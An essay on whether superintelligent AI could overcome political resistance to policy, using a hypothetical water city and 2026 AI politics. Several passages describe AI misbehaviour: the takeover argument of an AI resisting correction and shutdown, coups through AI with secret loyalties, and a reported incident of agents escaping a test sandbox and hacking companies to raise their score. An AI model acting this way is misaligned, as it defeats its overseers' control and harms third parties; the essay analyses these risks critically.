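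The result was impressive at the time, but agreeing on a statement is much easier than agreeing on who loses $80,000. Participants also had to read and write a good deal, which limits how many people can take part, so newer projects have an AI agent hold the discussion in their place.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website of this kind. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes and then joins discussions on its own. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same phrase, and longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The agents seem to have filled the gaps in what they knew about their users with the AI model's usual views.

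Users seldom noticed or corrected this. Only 8 of 91 had ever changed an opinion their agent had submitted. The researchers also compared ten ways of combining the opinions into one statement, but none was best at both representing the agents and giving policymakers something definite to act on. Statements lost support when they specified who should do what and by when. In the water city, everyone might similarly endorse "clean water for all" until the statement included the $90 charge.

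These results are tentative, because most of the comparisons used other AI models as judges and only 33 opinions came from interviews about the topic. They still suggest a risk in bargaining, since a delegate that fills in a household's missing preferences with a typical person's could agree to compensation that the household would have rejected as too low.

Andrew Hall, who wants each citizen to have an AI delegate, tested bargaining more directly in a class of thirty Stanford students. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, which Hall wrote with two colleagues, describes how the students taught agents their views. The agents then voted on ten proposals from company shareholders and matched their students' votes 62 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Two agents matched all ten votes, and their students had pressed them to ask difficult questions or argue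 back.

Hall's team then put the agents into a small legislature, with 100 tokens each to buy and sell votes on three proposals. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the other two, as a skilled politician might. But most agents bargained poorly. Agents often paid others who were already voting their way, and one voted against its student on every proposal. The students had told their agents what they wanted but seldom how much they wanted it, which a negotiator needs to know to decide what to give up.

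These agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the tokens were worth nothing outside the game. The experiment is therefore little evidence about a superintelligence, which would presumably work out whose vote it needed to buy. It does show that deals are easy to enforce inside a computer. Once an agent had accepted a bribe, the software recorded the promised vote whatever the agent did afterwards. A city councillor's vote can't be fixed in this way, and a contract to sell it would be a crime.

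Agents did better with ordinary goods. Free Systems describes a test at Anthropic in which agents for 69 employees made 186 deals worth about $4,000 in total, and the employees were mostly satisfied. Other research it cites found that people with weaker models got worse deals and often didn't notice. If the fleet owner pays for the best negotiator and the households use a free one, the households may get a bad deal and still be satisfied with it. Krier suggests that governments could give poorer people vouchers for good agents.

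A mediator also needs both sides' trust. One reader of a newsletter from the research group Forethought argued that AI's main benefit would be its neutrality, because a trusted go-between would allow deals that nobody attempts now. The operators are unlikely to see the council's own AI as neutral, but they might accept a system that both sides had chosen and could inspect.

### Paying the losers out of growth

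If AI makes everyone much richer, the winners may be able to pay the losers without much negotiation. At the 20 percent annual growth that Amodei calls a dream scenario, incomes double in less than four years. Suppose households then value piped water at $200 a year instead of $100, while the pipes still cost $40. Their combined gain rises from $60 million to $160 million. The city could offer every operator $120,000 without investigating anyone's finances, pay the workers their $10 million, and leave the households with $90 million. The theorems no longer apply, because the deal is worthwhile even if every operator has the largest possible loss.

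This works only if the gains grow faster than the losses and the cost of the pipes. Richer households may also buy more from the tankers, so the tanker owners would have more to lose, and pipe layers may want higher wages, which would make the pipes cost more. If the cost of the pipes and everyone's losses double too, the households gain $120 million but have to pay $140 million, so the deal still fails.

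A lack of money also isn't always what prevents compensation. Nacke and colleagues found that no country's own spending on coal compensation exceeded 0.1 percent of its national income a year. Determined governments can spend far more. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of a year's government spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Many people would rather leave a problem unsolved than reward those who caused it, and greater wealth may not change their minds.

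### What money may not buy

Some people would lose status, which growth can't replace. Status depends on rank, so however rich a city becomes, it can't make everyone more important than their neighbours. The owner of a tanker fleet may enjoy deciding which streets get water, and might be insulted by the offer of a pension for giving that up.

In 1876, Japan's government tried to buy out the entire samurai class by replacing their hereditary stipends with government bonds. It also banned most samurai from wearing swords in public. Most submitted, but thousands joined a rebellion the next year. Inflation soon reduced the bonds' value. The samurai had several grievances, so we can't tell how many rebels a larger payment would have deterred. Still, the outcome fits the idea that money can win over many but not all members of a privileged group.

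Power is harder still to buy, because a ruler who gives it up can no longer enforce the bargain. Augusto Pinochet left Chile's presidency in 1990 but remained head of the army until 1998, when he became a senator for life, which protected him from prosecution at home. In October of that year, British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge. An AI adviser that knew this history would warn a dictator about it before he accepted an offer of safe retirement.

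The water city's mayor has less to fear, and a good mediator might find something the mayor wants as much as the power to hand out tanker water. The pipes could reach the mayor's loyal districts first, or the mayor could take credit for them before the next election. Negotiators often settle disputes by adding benefits like these to a deal, and a superintelligence could search far more combinations than a human mediator. It might still find none that the mayor would accept, or only ones that the city should refuse, such as a promise to cancel the election.

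## Acting without the blockers' cooperation

If the mayor turns down every offer, the city may still be able to lay the pipes. A council can enforce its lawful decisions, and a court can overrule an official. Someone could also seize power and give orders. AI could help with all of these, and much of the technology would be the same for the lawful and unlawful routes.

### The missing implementation plan

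State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. When Fukuyama writes that nobody has an implementation plan for "city X", he is partly describing a lack of it. At least one very poor city, Phnom Penh, overcame that lack without AI. In 1993, after years of war, its water utility reached about a quarter of the city and lost about 70 percent of its water to leaks and theft. Its new director, Ek Sonn Chan, sent staff door to door to find out who was connected. He also installed meters, disciplined employees who sold water on the side, and raised the price. When an army general refused to pay and held a gun to his head, Chan came back with armed men and cut off the general's water. By 2008 the utility served about 90 percent of the city and lost about 6 percent of its water.

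Chan succeeded despite residents who didn't want to pay, dishonest staff and an armed customer, so the obstacles on Fukuyama's list can be overcome. But he had foreign grants and loans and the prime minister's support. An AI could have done his surveys and accounts much faster, but it could not have supplied the armed men.

Better administration can also bring in money. Suppose a utility delivers 60 percent of the water it pumps, bills for 70 percent of what it delivers and collects 80 percent of what it bills. It earns money on about 34 percent of its water. If better leak detection, records and collection raised each share to 90 percent, it would earn money on about 73 percent. Its income would more than double without raising the charge, and the finance minister would have less reason to object.

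A city still needs money up front. It can't carry out a plan that pays for itself in five years if it can't borrow for that long. Tyler Cowen, talking to The UnPopulist about the American government in 2026, said that "so much of state capacity rides on the simple question" of whether the money is there.

### What AI has done in government so far

The evidence is mixed and comes from systems much weaker than a superintelligence. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants reported that Microsoft's Copilot assistant saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. But when the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot in 2025, it found no robust evidence that the saved time made staff more productive. In the United States, ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a cost-cutting team had used an AI tool to identify contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The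 tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only $35,000.

AI has had more success at finding what people hide. In nine French departments, software searched aerial photographs and found more than 20,000 swimming pools that owners had not declared for tax. This brought in about €10 million. A water utility could similarly look for green gardens on streets with no registered taps.

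Someone still has to tell such a system what to look for. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, points out that crime-prediction software would send police mainly to business districts if it also accounted for the value of the damage. The same choice arises with stolen water. Suppose 900 households have illegal taps that each take 100 litres a day, while ten factories each take 50,000. A system set to find the most thefts will send inspectors to the households, while one set to find the most stolen water will send them to the factories.

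Officials also resist systems that monitor them. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a scheme in the Indian state of Rajasthan that used time-stamping machines to check whether nurses came to work. Absent nurses lost pay, and attendance roughly doubled at first. Then health administrators excused more and more absences, and within 18 months the scheme had no effect. In China, a system called Zero Trust searched official databases for signs of corruption. It had caught 8,721 government employees by 2019, according to the South China Morning Post, but several of the local governments testing it had already switched it off.

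Albania gave AI a grander role in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named a system called Diella minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Three months later, prosecutors accused the head of the state agency that had developed Diella of rigging tenders, and a court put the agency head under house arrest. She may be innocent, but the case shows a weakness in this use of AI. An official who controls the system's data, or decides which contracts it receives, has little to fear from it.

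In Rajasthan, the administrators already knew which nurses were absent and chose not to punish them, so a smarter machine would not have saved the scheme. AI would probably add most to state capacity where a leader wants results but can't get them, as in Phnom Penh in 1993, and much less where the leader shares in the bribes.

A superintelligent AI might do more by taking over the work than by watching the people who do it. If households pay their water bills by phone, collectors never handle the cash and so can't steal it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that governments start removing the rules that make it needlessly difficult for them to use advanced AI. But when AI takes over a job, the people who did it lose any money they were stealing as well as their pay.

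### The power to withhold work

Many people can block a government, even without a formal veto, because it needs their work. They can strike, delay or refuse an order to stop good policies as well as bad ones.

| Who can refuse | Why the government needs them | A reform they could stop | An abuse they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility workers | They run the pumps | Automatic meters | Cutting off districts that voted against the mayor |
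| Clerks | They keep records and send payments | A simpler billing system | Secret payments to the mayor's friends |
| Police and soldiers | They use force on the government's behalf | Arresting the water sellers | Firing on protesters |
| Taxpayers | They supply the money | A higher water charge | A war that nobody voted for |

Suppose a strike at the water utility costs the city $500,000 a day, so the mayor will pay a lot to end it. If machines could keep nine tenths of the service running, the cost would fall to $50,000 a day, and the mayor could wait for months. The workers would lose their power to stop automatic meters, but also their power to stop the mayor from cutting off water to a disloyal district.

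Workers can anticipate being replaced, and they have the most leverage before the machines arrive. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers closed the ports of the East and Gulf coasts for three days, partly over automation. They won a contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of those ports until 2030. Fukuyama's unionised water workers could try the same. So where workers organise in time, automating their jobs may require their consent, even though it would no longer be needed once the machines were running.

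People often disagree about whether a particular refusal is obstruction or protection. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the US Treasury, resisted giving Elon Musk's cost-cutting team access to the system that sends out federal payments. The administration put him on leave, and he retired. The team's supporters saw him as a bureaucrat obstructing an elected president, while its critics thought he was protecting the public's money and private data. The team got access within days, but a court then restricted it. If payments were automated, there might be nobody in Lebryk's position to refuse, and the court would be left to find out what had happened.

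*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, December 2025) calls AI "a power-enhancing technology". It can help people who want to concentrate power just as it can help people who want to spread it. This fits the evidence on state capacity. A tool that lets Chan collect every water bill would also let an unscrupulous director find every household that had signed a petition.

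### Seizing power with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group, or even one person, could seize a country without many others' cooperation once AI can replace those people. Coup leaders have so far needed that cooperation, and sometimes people have refused it. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

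They describe three dangers. The head of a government or company could deploy AI workers that obey one person instead of the law. Someone who helps build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty that would remain after others came to rely on them. And a small group could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at the skills that matter in a struggle for power.

The fewer people a plot needs, the more likely it is to stay secret. If each participant has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 1,000 people has about a 0.004 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs 20 has an 82 percent chance. AI could therefore make a coup more likely without replacing every soldier and clerk.

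Nobody has carried out such a coup, so this argument is about what could happen. It depends partly on machines that can use force, and robots are improving more slowly than software. Rivals of the plotters would also have AI. Davidson and colleagues propose AI systems that won't help with a coup, outside checks of those systems for secret loyalties, and access to the best systems for several parties at once. These remedies would mostly restore the possibility of refusal, which automation removes.

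People could also lose their leverage without any plot. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need human workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy or content, and people with less economic power find it harder to protect their political rights. Each step can look sensible, because companies that refuse to automate lose business to those that do. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its owner wants isn't enough to prevent this.

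Oil states offer a partial precedent. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. That suggests people can keep political power after losing economic leverage if strong institutions already protect it. People would also still have the vote, though it protects them only while somebody is willing to carry out the result.

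MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about timing in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They list a human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence, as a danger separate from a takeover by AI itself, and argue that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before AI begins to improve very rapidly. Afterwards, those who hold power may have no reason to bargain.

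### Could AI conquer the world but not a water mafia?

Many of the people who worry most about AI think it could take control from humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from an AI. Whatever goal an AI has, it is likely to find it useful to stay switched on, gather resources and keep that goal unchanged. If it also learns to improve itself, it may become far more intelligent than people. When they notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists. It plans and persuades so much better than they do that it can foresee and counter almost anything they try.

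An AI that could defeat every army and government could surely defeat 500 tanker operators, so anyone who accepts the takeover argument should reject Fukuyama's claim that a superintelligent machine would have "no way" of overcoming the city's obstacles. If Fukuyama is right, that is a reason to doubt the takeover argument, since officials, guards and soldiers would be in the way of a takeover too.

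Fukuyama seems to hold both views. In *Delegation and Destruction*, an essay RealClearBooks listed in June 2025, he writes that he has come to better appreciate the real dangers of AI. The podcast episode *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, based on one of his posts, is about AI's existential threat to humanity, and its subtitle includes the warning that "we are going to delegate too much authority to machines."

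That word "delegate" may resolve the conflict. If AI becomes dangerous because people hand it authority, it could be dangerous elsewhere and still be powerless in a city that has given it none. But then "no way" means "no way unless someone puts it in charge", and a city could put it in charge of laying the pipes.

A better answer is that an aligned AI won't use some of the means a hostile one would. Seizing power needs nobody's consent. An AI that didn't care about people could threaten the mayor, deceive the council and kill the tanker operators. An aligned AI obeys the law and respects people's right to refuse, so it gives up the methods that would work most reliably and can be much less effective than a hostile AI of the same intelligence.

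However, this does little to protect the water mafia. The law gives armed extortionists no right to refuse, and an aligned AI could help honest police trace their money, protect witnesses and prepare a case for trial. It has to hold back far more with the finance minister, the union and the residents, who all have a right to say no. The hardest case is a city where the police chief, the prosecutor and the judge all take the mafia's money. There the AI might help a national investigator or a newspaper. If the mafia controlled every office that could lawfully act, the AI would have no lawful way to use force against it.

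The surest way past all the blockers is therefore to take away everyone's power to refuse, which is also the outcome that people who study AI risk most want to prevent. If a benevolent AI did this and laid the pipes within a year, the residents would have clean water, but they could not stop the AI if it made a mistake about something else. They also couldn't have known beforehand that it was benevolent, because a hostile AI would have made the same promises. According to the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report*, Andrew Hall makes a related argument that good intentions and published principles are not enough for the companies that build AI. He follows James Madison, who held that even a good government must be governed.

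### Weak, or only slower?

An AI that respects refusals can still try another lawful route. Suppose it can help the imaginary city through a cheap purifier, a buyout of the operators, a referendum, a prosecution of the armed sellers or a loan from the national government. If each of these five routes independently has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in any year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent a year, and the average wait is about two and a half years. With only one route, the average wait would be ten years.

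In practice, the same obstacle can block several routes. A hostile national government, for example, might ban the purifier, refuse the loan and cancel the referendum. Suppose one city in five has a government that can lawfully block all five routes and never changes its mind. After ten years, almost all the other cities would have clean water, but that fifth would not. Political opposition would have delayed an aligned superintelligence in most cities and stopped it in only a few. The real proportion might be very different, but the sceptics are right only if nearly every city has a government that can and will block every route.

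If dirty water kills 200 people a year in the city, about 500 people die during an average wait of two and a half years, and the AI could perhaps have saved them by ignoring one minister. This is the best argument for letting it override people. But an AI that may ignore a minister needs somebody to check its estimate of the deaths, and the minister is one of the people who would normally do that.

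Moving slowly can also save lives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American response to the Cuban missile crisis. He believed that if the government had had only 24 hours to decide, it would have chosen a different course, "filled with far more risks." At ten times the speed, the whole crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Laying water pipes is much less dangerous than a nuclear confrontation, so there is less reason to delay it. A superintelligence might reasonably lay pipes quickly but move slowly on anything that nobody could undo.

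### Who decides what counts as a solution?

The example so far assumes that the pipes are a solution and that the people blocking them are selfish or mistaken. Rehak argues that people who hope for an "apolitical" AI make this kind of assumption too easily. Hardly anyone objects to software that predicts when a machine will break down, because people agree on both the aim and the method. They also agree that children should learn more, but not on how closely school software may monitor them. When the task is to make "better" political decisions, they don't even agree on the aim. An AI needs a goal before it can look for the best way to reach it, so Rehak thinks it is circular to expect AI to produce the agreement on a goal that it needs at the start.

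Even ending world hunger, which almost everyone supports, raises such disputes. Governments could cancel debts, rewrite trade treaties or give food away, and each option would put the burden on different people. Rehak makes the same point about sustainability, arguing that the main problem there is power rather than a lack of information.

Rehak's argument is stronger against a system that optimises a fixed target than against one that can talk to people. A superintelligence could ask a million households what they want from their water supply and show them where their wishes conflict. It might find that many disagreements come from misunderstandings. It could still only give its opinion, not prove, that a tap in the poorest district matters more than a lower charge for everyone.

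In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) go further and question whether solving social problems is mainly a task for one very intelligent mind. They draw on the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, who regard democracy as a kind of intelligence that belongs to a whole society. Dewey wrote that social problems exist because interests conflict, and that democracy brings these conflicts into the open, where people can judge them. Anderson argues that democracies can solve problems because they include everyone, revise decisions that turn out badly and let people object.

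Anderson's example is the groups that managed forests in India and Nepal. Women used the forests most, but some groups admitted only one member per household, usually a man, and held meetings when women had work to do at home. Leaving women out made the groups less effective as well as less fair. A water planner could make the same mistake by consulting heads of households instead of the women and children who carry the water.

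A superintelligence could avoid that mistake by interviewing everyone, so the need for information doesn't by itself require a vote. Dewey and Anderson's other reason is harder to answer. People who live under a decision have a claim to take part in it, even if someone else would have decided better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this doesn't require a referendum on everything, since elected representatives or citizens' assemblies can also give people a say. But these bodies can fail too, and Fukuyama's city may already have an elected council that has discussed its water for decades.

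O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, thinks the talk of superintelligence itself takes decisions away from the public. He argues that AI companies present choices about surveillance, work and public services as technical puzzles and claim that only they can solve them in time. Citizens can decide whether the police should use AI to predict crime without understanding how it learns, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines. He thinks the main question is "who gets to decide what kinds of intelligence we build and sustain."

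O'Sullivan is right that expertise about machines doesn't give anyone a special right to choose a society's goals. He is less convincing when he attributes warnings about superintelligence to the profit motives of the people who make them, because a company can gain from a true warning. He also treats superintelligence mostly as a distraction from present harms, which leaves open what a democracy should do if it arrives.

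### Vetoes that protect people

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, mock writers who expect artificial general intelligence to dissolve "the dross and cruft of human institutions" and leave only progress. Some procedures that look wasteful have saved lives. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she thought the evidence of its safety was too thin, despite the manufacturer's repeated complaints about the delay. Thalidomide turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in countries where officials had allowed it.

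Experts can also be wrong about what counts as a solution. In the 1960s and 1970s, many considered rapid population growth an urgent problem and sterilisation one of the remedies. During India's state of emergency, when Indira Gandhi's government had suspended elections and jailed its opponents, doctors sterilised more than eight million people in one year, many of them under pressure. Voters voted the government out at the next election, in 1977. The people who hid from the sterilisation teams were arguably blocking a known solution, as this debate defines it.

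Vetoes can be worth having even if most of the proposals they stop are good. Suppose that of 100 proposals, 90 would each gain a country $10 million and ten would each cost it $200 million. If the country adopts them all, it loses $1.1 billion. If vetoes stop half of the good proposals and nine of the ten bad ones, it gains $250 million.

Better forecasts could change this. If a superintelligence screened the proposals so well that only one in 100 was harmful, adopting them all would produce an expected gain of $790 million, compared with $475 million under the same vetoes. A society with a reliable adviser could therefore manage with fewer vetoes. But this calculation assumes that everyone agrees on which proposals are bad and that the adviser is honest. Vetoes also protect against a dishonest adviser, so removing them on the adviser's recommendation would be risky.

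Some vetoes protect the public better than others. Kelsey had no stake in thalidomide, and anyone could examine her reasons. The tanker operators are defending their own income, and some of them use guns to do so. Courts and legislatures already make such distinctions when they require officials to give reasons and to step aside if they have a personal interest. An AI could help enforce these rules without deciding whose veto should count.

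### The quarrel of November 2026

How much to hand over to AI became a public dispute on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills described a debate over whether people should step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box" and cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

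Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination.

He distinguished between letting AI govern people and letting it do particular jobs. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he said that giving AI more freedom to drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software is clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. He added that slowing or stopping some uses may make sense, to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to develop stronger AI by itself.

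Amodei's rivals presented themselves as defenders of human control. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI against a loss of "agency and control". It also notes that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. All three men run competing AI businesses, and none publicly defended the view that Axios attributed to some of Anthropic's staff.

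Amodei's distinction is useful in clear cases. In the water city, running the pumps is a job, and setting the charge is a decision for the council. But an AI that schedules repairs also decides which district goes without water in a dry week. If it sent the council 1,000 such choices a month, the councillors would need 83 hours to consider them at five minutes each, and would probably approve most of them unread.

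If people's power to refuse depends on others needing their work, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, then handing over enough jobs to AI could weaken self-government without anyone voting for that. The council might still have the legal right to overrule the AI but have no one left who could run the pumps without it. To keep a real choice, the council would have to keep paying and training some people to do that work, and a finance minister looking for savings would probably want to cut those jobs first.

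## What AI companies' own political record shows

The companies that build the most capable AI want things that other people can refuse them. They need sites for data centres, and several of their leaders have asked for laws that would slow AI development. These companies can use the strongest models, including some they have not released. If having more capable AI readily led to political success, they should be getting what they want.

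### Forty defeats in 41 votes

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Texans also elected a governor who had called for a temporary halt to construction and a senator who had called for an end to the industry's sales tax exemption (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

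Voters worried about electricity costs, local control and the speed of data center expansion, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). The companies answered with jobs and investment. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI and others are now trying to rebrand their building plans and promising perks to the towns involved.

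These perks are side payments, and the companies can afford them. Suppose a data centre earns $100 million a year and raises the bills of 10,000 nearby households by $120 each. The owner could repay them all with $1.2 million, or 1.2% of those earnings. But if the data centre raises bills by $20 for each of five million households on the same grid, full compensation would take all $100 million. Money also does little to win over people who object to the noise or don't believe the promise.

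Olson's theory seems to predict the opposite result, since a few companies had billions at stake and each household had much less. But once a measure is on the ballot, taking part takes very little effort. Residents also did much of the work of getting the measures onto the ballot. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) found that more than half began as citizen initiatives.

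This also means that 40 defeats in 41 votes exaggerates the industry's weakness. Opponents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win, and companies build in many places that never hold one. Georgia alone has more than 300 data centre facilities, according to *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War* (Lansing, 2026).

### How the industry won Harwood

The one exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than 1,000 people, where 325 of 430 voters rejected a measure that would have required independent reviews, public hearings and written findings for future large projects. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that the measure would not have affected the data centre already under construction there, and that the mayor denies the vote was a simple referendum on data centres.

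The campaign against the measure used familiar methods. According to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), the mayor opposed the measure, and the regional chamber of commerce helped pay for leaflets against it. Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the campaign for the measure, complained that officials had made it sound burdensome in the ballot summary. He said he would probably have voted against it himself if he had read only the summary.

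The developer had already won its main victory, the council's approval, with less publicity. Rogelberg reports that the mayor signed a confidentiality agreement with the company in July 2025. Residents heard about the project in August, and the council approved it in September. A company has little need for a persuasive AI if it can settle matters with a council before residents find out.

It is unclear how much the companies spent on the 41 measures, or whether they used AI in the campaigns. The votes test whether AI companies can overcome political resistance. But experts don't broadly agree that each town would be better off with a data centre, so data centres are not a known solution in the sense used in this debate, and the people who opposed them may have been right.

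### A slowdown that nobody wants to start

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. A week later, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures at first (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,324. Simon Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories.

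They asked the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) points out that they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

The obstacle among the companies is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if both cooperated. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race, and the figures below show what one of them expects to be worth, allowing for the risk of a disaster.

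| This company's choice | If its rival slows down | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | $70 billion | $20 billion |
| Race | $90 billion | $50 billion |

Racing pays more whatever the rival does, so both companies race and end up with $50 billion each instead of $70 billion. A law that fined any company that raced $40 billion would reduce the bottom row to $50 billion and $10 billion. Slowing down would then pay more in both columns. Both companies could sincerely want this law and still race until it passed.

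On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace AI development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that his rivals quickly agreed. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, Altman backed the idea at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed its direction at 7 p.m. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they were seeking "regulatory capture", which means getting a regulator to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

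Sacks's test is weaker than it looks, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both keep racing in the example above. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. This small sacrifice is some evidence of sincerity, though a company might also delay a model for commercial reasons.

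The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It has no penalties, so it does not change the figures in the table. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. His proposal would also let the government block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

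VandeHei and Allen observe that Amodei's first appeal had produced no new laws after eleven weeks. That is a very short time for Congress, particularly around an election. Amodei had expected political institutions to move slowly, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

### Why the slowdown is stuck

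Sacks repeated his charge in November, arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of regulation and small ones can't. He has a point, since a $20 million audit would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earned $40 million. A rule that benefits large companies can still be a good one, however. Congress could also exempt small developers, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, because people can download them and strip their safeguards.

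International rivalry makes the problem worse, because an American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese competitors. A longer slowdown would require an agreement with China, and each government would need a way to check that the other was keeping it. AI might help with the technical part of this commitment problem by finding ways to detect secret training.

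A superintelligent AI would be less useful against distrust. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that members of both parties complain about AI executives. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Anthropic had also published a draft safety bill that would override state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed. One of its senior policy officials then backed away from parts of the bill. Anthropic may not have asked its AI model, Claude, how Washington would react, but if it did, the answer didn't help.

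Pacing AI is not clearly a known solution either. Many insiders support it, but the July signatories themselves said that the tools for it don't exist yet. They face both the political difficulty that Fukuyama describes and a gap in knowledge.

### Two networks of AI money

AI companies and investors have also become a vested interest. In the 2026 midterms they spent money through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts their spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Most of the money came through two networks with different goals.

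| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic and Dario Amodei, among others |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

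Bores, a New York state assembly member who had co-written the state's main AI safety law, came second in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First supported him and spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, which opposed him. Leading the Future's opponent lost, but the nomination went to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, so more than two fifths of their spending went to supporting or opposing Bores.

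They were much more cautious in the general election. The most they spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner in which AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money. Their side lost nine of them. But most of the money spent on those losses came from cryptocurrency companies, including $64 million in Ohio. Democrats also won control of Congress in the same election (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of the Republicans these groups backed might have lost anyway.

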